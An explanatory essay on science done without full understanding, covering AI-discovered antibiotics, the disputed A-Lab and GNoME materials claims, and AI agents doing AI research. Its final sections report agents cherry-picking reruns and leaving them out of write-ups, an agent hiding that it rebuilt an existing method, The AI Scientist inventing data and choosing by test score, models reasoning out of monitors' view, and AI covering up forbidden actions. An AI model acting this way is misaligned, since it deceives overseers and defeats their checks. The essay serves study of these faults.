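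Many of the 51 were known antibiotics that the network had rediscovered. James Collins, one of the project's leaders, recalls in Borfitz (2024), *AI Could Assist in the Quest for New Antibiotics*, that this left colleagues "intrigued but unimpressed". The team therefore looked for a molecule that was unlike the training examples, had low predicted toxicity and had already reached preclinical or clinical research. One met all three conditions. Other researchers had studied it as a diabetes treatment, and the team renamed it halicin, after the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The network had ranked it only 89th, so the team's criteria mattered as much as the score.

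At this point the team knew that halicin killed bacteria but not how. The usual first step is to grow bacteria with the drug until some become resistant, and then see which genes have changed. No resistant *E. coli* had appeared after 30 days, so the researchers looked at which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to halicin. The genes for swimming became less active, a change that earlier work had linked to damage to the cell's energy supply.

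Bacteria pump protons out through their membrane, which makes the outside more acidic than the inside and also creates a voltage. Protons flowing back in supply much of the cell's energy. The team suspected that halicin destroyed the difference in acidity, and tested what should follow:

- Halicin should be weaker in alkaline surroundings, and it was.
- The cells should raise their voltage to compensate, and a dye that responds to voltage showed that they did.
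- Halicin should interfere with tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the difference in acidity to enter the cell, but help kanamycin, which relies on the voltage. It did both.

So by the time the paper appeared, researchers could explain roughly how halicin worked and predict how it would behave alongside other drugs. They understood the drug reasonably well, although the network that found it was still opaque.

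In mice, halicin cleared or nearly cleared wounds infected with a bacterium that resisted the usual antibiotics. It also eliminated the gut infection *C. difficile* in all four animals treated. Later results were more mixed. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a single dose had low toxicity, but that rats absorbed the drug poorly and cleared it quickly. This makes halicin a more plausible treatment for gut infections than for infections elsewhere. High doses for 90 days caused weight loss and slight kidney inflammation. Resistance also appeared with longer exposure. After 90 days, stopping *Staphylococcus aureus* took eight times as much halicin, and stopping *E. coli* took four times as much.

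More than six years after its discovery, halicin is still not a medicine. Researchers understand its mechanism fairly well, but that was not enough, because they can infer little from it about how well a rat's gut absorbs the drug.

### Two ways to recover an explanation

Collins's group next tried to find out what a network had learned about antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong and colleagues tested about 39,000 molecules for their effect on *S. aureus* and on human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more molecules. For the promising ones, a program removed atoms and bonds a few at a time and scored what was left, looking for a small piece that still scored highly. For penicillin, this search should end at a piece containing the four-atom ring that attacks the bacterium.

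The team tested 283 molecules, and those built around the pieces it had identified were more likely to work. One new class killed drug-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced infections in mice. Collins told Borfitz that the program had identified five important pieces, and that a chemist working by intuition might not have chosen them.

The pieces explain the network's scores, which helps a chemist decide which parts of a molecule to keep. But they do not show what the molecule does to a bacterium, and the researchers needed laboratory experiments to learn that. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the new class disrupts the proton system in bacterial membranes while largely sparing human membranes.

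Stokes's laboratory, by then at McMaster University in Canada, found a drug called enterololin without AI, then used AI to suggest how it works. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (Catacutan, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a screen of 10,747 molecules against a strain of *E. coli* common in people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The researchers then used DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein by refining a rough guess step by step. It predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins out of the cell's inner membrane. *E. coli* needs these fatty proteins to build its outer membrane.

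MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes how Stokes's group tested the prediction. They grew resistant bacteria and found that the mutations were mostly in the genes for LolCDE. They also measured which genes responded to the drug, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the supply of the suspected target. All three experiments supported the prediction.

In *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, Dillon (2025) reports that the prediction took 100 seconds, and that the whole study of the mechanism took six months and cost $60,000. Pharmaceutical Technology gives that cost in Canadian dollars, which is about US$43,000. Stokes says a thorough study can take up to two years and cost about $2 million.

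The saving may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The resistant bacteria pointed to LolCDE by themselves, and growing them is a routine step that the group would probably have taken anyway. The same laboratory had found the target of an earlier antibiotic, abaucin, in much this way, and that target is part of the same protein system. According to the paper's abstract, a clue from the newer drug's chemical structure also helped. DiffDock would probably have helped little with halicin, which seems to act on the membrane's acidity rather than bind to a particular protein.

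Knowing the target has already proved useful. Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, question the claim that enterololin affects only one family of bacteria, because it also has a moderate effect on *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family but has the same type of LolCDE. Someone who knows the target can better guess which helpful gut bacteria are at risk. Gartrell and colleagues also report that the drug does not easily get through the outer membrane. Adding a second drug that weakens this membrane reduced the amount of enterololin needed to stop the Crohn's strain about 500-fold.

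Stokes told MIT CSAIL that researchers have long been able to find molecules that kill bacteria in a dish, but that finding out what the molecules do is harder. He thinks nobody can turn them into safe and effective treatments without knowing this. That is an overstatement, since lithium and ether became treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. But his reasons are practical, because knowing the mechanism helps researchers set doses and improve the molecule. A trial can replace an explanation when there is one finished drug to test, but it is much less help to a chemist who has fifty variants of a molecule and has to decide which one to make next.

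### Should medicine ask for accuracy before explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for putting accuracy before explanation. He was writing about AI systems that help with diagnosis and treatment decisions, but his argument rests on the history of medicine and applies to drugs as well. London notes that doctors have used many treatments successfully without knowing how they worked, and have also relied on plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, an explanation can give people more confidence than it deserves. He would therefore ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at a defined task, but would not reject an accurate system just because nobody can explain it.

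A trial of two heart drugs supports him. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent these deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The doctors had trusted a wrong mechanism, and they learned this only because someone tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

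The best reply is the case of terfenadine, a hay fever drug that went on sale in the United States in 1985. It had passed its trials, and millions of people took it safely. But some who took it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin developed a dangerous heart rhythm, and some of them died.

Here the mechanism of the harm was unknown, which counts against London. An enzyme in the liver normally converts nearly all terfenadine into fexofenadine before the drug reaches the heart. Ketoconazole and erythromycin block this enzyme, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and blocks a channel that heart cells use to reset themselves between beats. Once researchers understood this, they could predict which other drugs would be dangerous with terfenadine. Terfenadine's maker replaced it with fexofenadine, which relieves hay fever without blocking the channel. Drug companies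 now routinely check new molecules for the same effect before giving them to people. They would not have learned to do this from a trial of terfenadine alone, however large.

London could still reply that doctors knew why terfenadine relieved hay fever: it blocks histamine. That explanation would have satisfied a regulator who demanded one. They did not know how the drug could do harm, and nobody can list every way a drug might. The first warnings came from doctors who reported what had happened to their patients.

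London seems right that regulators should not refuse a drug with good trial results just because its mechanism is unknown. But trials and doctors' reports reveal harms one drug at a time, often after people have been hurt, while the explanation of terfenadine's harm has protected people from drugs invented later. This is a strong reason to keep studying a drug after it is in use. It also suggests that researchers should spend at least as much effort on how a drug might do harm as on why it works.

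### AI-found drugs in trials

The drugs that have advanced furthest with AI's help are not antibiotics, and they had a known or proposed mechanism before their main trials began. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill found using physical simulation and machine learning, blocks an enzyme that researchers had already linked to the disease. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval.

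Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, depends more heavily on AI, which helped both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in June 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest daily dose. It fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

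Recursion, another company that uses AI, dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025 after longer follow-up of patients did not confirm the early signs of benefit. The drug had come from a search for molecules that made diseased cells look healthier.

AI-found antibiotics are further behind. In April 2026, Gartrell and colleagues described tests of abaucin and enterololin only in cells and mice. Dillon reported that Stokes hoped to have enterololin ready for human trials within three years, or by 2028. In 2024, Borfitz quoted Collins as saying the new class from 2023 was "being advanced in the clinic", though Collins may have meant towards the clinic. In February 2026, Collins told MIT News that his group was designing antibiotics with properties that would make them stronger candidates for clinical development.

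Finding an active molecule is only one of the obstacles to developing a drug. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, write that about 90 per cent of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials because they are toxic or do not work. AI models can also predict toxicity and how the body will absorb a drug, but GARDP (2026), a nonprofit that develops antibiotics, notes that good training data are still scarce.

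Collins told Borfitz that antibiotics are a "broken market" because they are expensive to develop, sell cheaply and cure people within days or weeks. Many large companies have left the field. A new antibiotic could therefore wait years for someone to pay for a trial, even if it had a well-understood mechanism and excellent results in mice.

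## The A-Lab: an automated laboratory and the dispute over its new materials

Doctors can test a drug by counting the patients who recover, even if they don't understand how it works. But a chemist who tries to make a new material usually gets a powder and has to identify it. In November 2023 *Nature* published two linked papers in which computers and robots did most of the predicting, making and identifying of new materials. Other chemists soon argued that many of the identifications were wrong, which raises the question of whether people can even check applied work without understanding it.

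### What GNoME meant by a stable crystal

GNoME, from Google DeepMind, is a set of neural networks that predict the energy of a crystal. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidate crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones. The networks picked out promising candidates, and the team calculated their energies with a slower method based on quantum mechanics. The team then trained the networks on the results and repeated the process. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the crystal structures the networks picked were stable, up from less than 6 per cent.

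"Stable" here means that no mixture of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy 1.0 electronvolt per atom below that of the pure elements, and someone proposes a new compound, AB₃. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover B, with half the atoms in each, for an average of 0.5 below. AB₃ is therefore stable if its energy is 0.6 below, but at 0.4 below it could release energy by splitting into AB and B. The lowest-energy competitors form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

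GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many of these competed with one another, which left 381,000 on the new hull, compared with 48,000 known before. A compound can therefore drop off the hull when someone finds a better competitor, and GNoME displaced at least 5,000 this way. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and don't show how to make the compounds.

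### How the A-Lab made and identified its products

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to make such compounds. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, and according to Berkeley Lab the test also used some of GNoME's computations. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the procedure:

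1. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five recipes for a target, and another proposes a temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure it with X-rays.
3. Software identifies what is in the product and estimates how much of it is the target.
4. If the target makes up less than half, another program uses the reactions seen so far to choose a new recipe.

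People refilled the powders and fixed occasional faults. The totals first published were 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent (Chemistry World, 2024).

The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at angles where

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the rays and the layers. A diffraction pattern is a graph with peaks at these angles, usually plotted against 2θ. The positions of the peaks give the spacings, and the heights depend on which atoms are in the layers.

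A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns for known compounds and for the target. In a step called Rietveld refinement, a second program then adjusted details of the suggested structures, such as their spacings and proportions, until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible.

### Known compounds in a new arrangement

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results on social media soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to re-examine the patterns. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

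Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds that the A-Lab's team had reported as new, ordered ones. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements are distributed at random over the same regular set of positions.

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted crystal, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that have none, so the arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms. With X-rays of the usual laboratory wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) ≈ 0.183, which puts a peak at 2θ ≈ 21.1°. If magnesium and nickel are mixed at random, every layer has the same average composition, so the arrangement repeats every 2.10 ångströms. There is then no peak at 21.1°,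 and the A-Lab's pattern had none.

The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fitted a random mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures it shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. In the A-Lab's product it was 4.203 ångströms wide, which implies that about 26 per cent of the metal atoms were nickel, close to the expected 25. So the product had the right ingredients in the right proportions, but it was a kind of magnesium–nickel oxide that chemists had studied for years.

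Heat explains why the prediction and the product differed. Random mixing lowers a crystal's free energy, which decides what is stable in a furnace, by

−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

for each atom on the shared positions, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and x the share of one element. For a quarter nickel at 1,000°C, this is about 0.06 electronvolts. If putting the atoms in order saves less energy than that, they will tend to mix. At absolute zero the term vanishes, so the calculation always favours whichever ordered arrangement has the lowest energy.

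Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. Some had more than one.

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound had been made as predicted but was already known | 3 |

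Five of the products were probably lead–antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. These oxides are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

### Was GNoME's list new or useful?

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found the same problem in GNoME's predictions. One entry places terbium and samarium on separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size and would almost certainly mix. They also picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the published list and traced all ten to known structures. The known structures were usually more symmetrical, because artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common kinds of symmetry account for about 16 per cent of crystals in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of measured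 structures, but only about 2 per cent of GNoME's list.

More than a tenth of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, most of which would be impractical to use. Cheetham and Seshadri would not call any of the entries materials yet, because they use that word only for compounds that do something useful. The main use the paper suggested was in solid batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri expected the proposed conductors to break down too easily at battery voltages.

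Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. Merchant and colleagues also report that 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project after they collected their data were in GNoME's list, and that the structures matched in 91 per cent of these cases. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict which elements will combine and in what proportions, and Cheetham and Seshadri agree that the overall compositions are credible. But it is weak evidence about ordering, because the Materials Project also represents every compound as ordered.

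### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him conceding that a human could do "a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also provided new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. That would not answer the main objection, since an ordered compound and its disordered version contain the same ingredients.

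In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data, then re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the official total is now 36 of 57 targets. Reviewers checked this re-analysis.

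In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede most of the argument about novelty, but they still count a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues do not, because ordering can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Their stricter standard is better for someone who wants a compound for those properties. The A-Lab's robots did make dozens of compounds quickly, and the looser standard is a reasonable measure of that.

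### A check that shared the search's mistake

The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so if chemists knew a compound only in its disordered form, its ordered version could look new. The A-Lab then compared its product with that ordered version. When the two forms had nearly identical diffraction patterns, a disordered product could fit well enough to pass.

A check is much weaker than its success rate suggests if it shares an assumption with the method it is checking. Suppose 24 of 36 products are misidentified. An independent check that catches nine errors in ten would miss two or three. A check that, like the original analysis, assumes every crystal is ordered could miss all 24, however often it was repeated. Unlike a bad weather forecast, which is exposed within days, a misidentified powder can go unnoticed for years.

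Palgrave and Schoop noticed the mistake because they knew which elements tend to mix, and therefore which known compounds to compare with the patterns. They did not need a new theory or any insight into the neural networks. People on the A-Lab's team also contributed to the mistake. When an automated fit was poor, they sometimes replaced the predicted structure with a disordered one by hand and still counted the product as a success. They knew that disorder occurred but apparently did not check whether someone had already reported the disordered compound.

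### Would better software have been enough?

One could conclude that the A-Lab just needed a better program. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports this view with an automated method that takes an ordered structure and looks for known disordered compounds from which that structure could derive. Of 35 A-Lab products, 22 had a known disordered parent, and the method found the same parent as Leeman and colleagues for 16 of them. Most of this work evidently does not require a specialist to examine every sample.

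But the method came after the specialists had identified the problem, and its developers used the specialists' answers to test it. It also does not cover crystals in which the atoms' positions are disordered as well as their identities. Software cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. The ordered form of one product, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, should have an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. For another, MgTi₂NiO₆, the ordered and disordered patterns have the same peaks and differ only slightly in height. In cases like this, a chemist may need a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

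So better automated checks would probably have prevented many of the errors, but someone would have to understand crystals well enough to design those checks. That person could put the knowledge into a program once for every laboratory to use, which is a much smaller demand than understanding each new compound and explaining every result.

Checking whether a compound is new also remains difficult. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) used a language model to search the web for signs that someone had already made a candidate, and experts then removed other unsuitable candidates. The team prepared 24 samples, but eight stuck to their crucibles, leaving 16 to measure. Seven of the 16 were successes, but *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) notes that six of them had reportedly been made before. Its team tried to make 34 predicted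 compounds from three databases. The paper advises chemists to fit both ordered and disordered models to every pattern, and adds that a compound missing from the ICSD may still be somewhere in the literature.

### Automated laboratories in 2026

Automated laboratories have continued to spread. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Attwood (2026), in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, reports on a new one at the University of Nottingham. A review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Under that rule, the A-Lab's team could have reported the same 17 days of work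 without calling its products new.

Measuring a property avoids part of the A-Lab's difficulty. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a search for solids that conduct lithium ions, which could be useful in batteries. One sample, heated to 450°C, had a conductivity of 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre. An AI agent detected small peaks in its X-ray pattern, probably from an ingredient that had not fully reacted, and raised the temperature in steps to 550°C. A closely related composition then reached 0.144, about three times as high, though the change in composition may explain some of the gain.

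The conductivity measurement is valid even if everyone is wrong about how the atoms are arranged. So when applied researchers want a property they can measure directly, they can check the result without understanding it. They still need to know what the sample is if they want to claim a new compound or predict how a variant will behave. In this case, the agent also used the X-ray pattern to decide what to change.

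The A-Lab now does some work closer to basic research. Slow reactions had hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make in 2023. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), researchers used its robots to react powders two at a time, to learn to predict the temperature at which solids start to react. Following an old rule of thumb, they set each furnace to two thirds of the lowest temperature, in kelvin, at which either ingredient melts, decomposes or otherwise changes.

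## AI systems doing AI research

A misidentified powder will probably only mislead the chemists who read about it. An unnoticed fault in an AI system can do more harm, because AI laboratories use their current systems to help build the next ones. Building these systems counts as applied research, since the aim is a working product. But the product is a neural network, which is opaque even when people do all the research. If AI systems do the research, people may also lose track of why the network was built the way it was.

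AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that it increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too. Clark also reports that models had a 50% success rate in 2022 on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by spring 2026 on tasks that take about 12 hours. In November the evaluator METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also from November, describes agents that run experiments and repair research infrastructure, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

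Outsiders can't always tell what AI contributed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. (Post-training teaches a network that can already continue text to do what users want.) OpenAI's 81-page document about the new models does not mention this.

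### Inventing a training method

An agent that can write code may not be able to run a whole research project. To test this, the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch then compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had published too recently for it to be in either model's training data.

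*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, which uses error messages to help train models to write code. Usually the only feedback in this training is whether each attempt passed, although the computer often returns an error message as well. If a program crashes because line 12 divides by zero, SDPO shows the model the error message, identifies which words the model would now choose differently, and trains it towards those choices, so the model acts as its own teacher.

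Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Its method also slowed training. When Epoch compared results after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and the best of many runs can make a useless method look good by chance. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and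 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the mechanisms of their methods in detail without making clear that these mechanisms did little or already existed.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. This is a single task, however, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier.

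The case for accepting less understanding in applied science than in basic science depends on being able to test a method without explaining it. Epoch's researchers could test the agents' methods this way, but only after they had found out how the agents got their scores. Running each method several times and reporting the average would have exposed the false gain without any theory of training. Careful checking still takes people's time, which the agents were meant to save.

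### Answering an open question

Epoch's agents had a score to improve, but much research begins with a question and no score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked people who had written the papers to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

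Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for graphics chips. They did all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven researchers Kirgis had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six hand-made statistics, found that none helped, and concluded that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half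 of their model budget unspent.

The agents were better at noticing failures than their papers suggest. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. The AI reviewer's judgement is hard to assess, because it might have rejected good papers too.

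Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by agents to disguise bad results. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents had no single score to raise, though the two studies also used different models for their main tests.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less open to a different approach. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The study is good evidence about mid-2026 models but weaker evidence about later ones.

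### Faults that a finished paper hides

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents an earlier system, The AI Scientist, which produces ideas, code, experiments and a finished manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that it was one of three submitted. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³).

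Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four kinds of bad practice in the second version of this system and in another called Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answers before. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to build programs that learned the rule.

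| Possible fault | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Asked for 4 datasets out of 20 | The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it could not; Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list |
| Training on the test data | Made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | No use of test data in training, but The AI Scientist reported 97% to 100% in 4 of 20 runs |
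| Reporting only the flattering measure | Offered two equally good measures that disagreed | No sign of this, but the choice often depended on which measure came first |
| Choosing what to report by test score | Reversed the test scores of five candidate projects | Both systems' choices followed the test scores |

The near-perfect scores came from runs where The AI Scientist had replaced the data with a smaller or invented set. Its papers sometimes left this out. A reader of those papers would have seen an excellent result, and only someone who knew about the wrong answers could tell it was impossible.

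The last fault, using test scores to choose between candidates, is the most damaging. Researchers normally choose between methods using one set of data and keep a separate test set for the end, so that the final score is a fair check. Luo and colleagues took five candidates ranked from best to worst and gave the worst one the best test score. The AI Scientist then chose it in 49 per cent of trials, compared with none before the change. A test score used to choose a method is no longer an independent check on it, much as the A-Lab's analysis was not an independent check on an assumption it shared with the prediction.

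Luo and colleagues tested whether reviewers could catch such faults by giving an AI auditor 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it still flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects as faulty. The team had inserted some of the faults by hand, and both systems relied on models that are now old. But a year later, Epoch's researchers also found in the records of much stronger models what the models' write-ups had left out. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

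### The case for speed

Faster AI research would bring earlier progress in AI's other uses, including the drug searches and weather forecasts that already help people. Clune expects systems like The AI Scientist to speed up discovery greatly if people develop them responsibly. Much of this research also has a measurable aim, such as training a network in less time, and agents already do well at such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly.

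Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that competition gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the loop, because the first to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage. This explains why one company may be unwilling to slow down alone, but it is a weaker reason for all of them to hurry. If they all spent an extra month studying their models, none would fall behind the others. A company can still reply that it cannot make its rivals wait, and that some of them may be less careful.

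A better argument for accepting less understanding now is the hope that AI will speed up safety research and so give us more understanding later. There is some evidence for this hope. Kirgis and colleagues describe a project by Wen and others in which teams of AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents did better than the humans they were compared with, though the comparison was limited.

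However, the researchers on that project could score the strong model's performance because they had the right answers, which people supervising a more capable system will often lack. Deciding whether a new model is safe is more like the open questions on which Kirgis's agents did badly. The AI Security Institute also warns that faster progress could outrun people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. If agents speed up measurable work more than open-ended work, they may widen this gap even while helping with safety.

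### The case for understanding

In June 2026, *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL. They argued that AI is developing faster than people's understanding of it, according to *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026).

- AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems. The search takes place among so many variables at once that human intuition is little help, so performance improves without people learning why.
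- AI systems increasingly deal with one another, in large groups whose communication may drift away from human language and reasoning.
- AI agents learn about people from the vast records of their conversations, and may come to understand people better than people understand them.

Epoch's results suggest that by autumn 2026 the first trend had not gone far in the invention of new methods. It is further along in tuning, where an agent can try thousands of settings and keep the ones that work. People may then have a faster training recipe without knowing which parts of it matter.

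The third trend is the most unusual because AI systems, unlike weather and proteins, adapt to the people who study them. Horvitz and West fear that AI output will increasingly match what people expect to see instead of what is true, and that people will become less curious and sceptical about it. Such errors would be hard to catch, since researchers usually look hardest at results that surprise them. Horvitz and West think people need to monitor both what AI systems do and how they change human goals and judgements. People also need to remain willing and able to question, audit and redirect the systems.

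As reported, the editorial's advice is to put understanding first, but it does not specify how much people need to understand, or what. To follow this advice, a laboratory must decide whether to work toward a complete account of its models or answer a few urgent questions.

### Interpretability researchers choose a nearer goal

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts that people could interpret and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

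One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while some partial tools work. Another is that researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. People may therefore learn less in future from the logs that Luo and colleagues want journals to collect. A third reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

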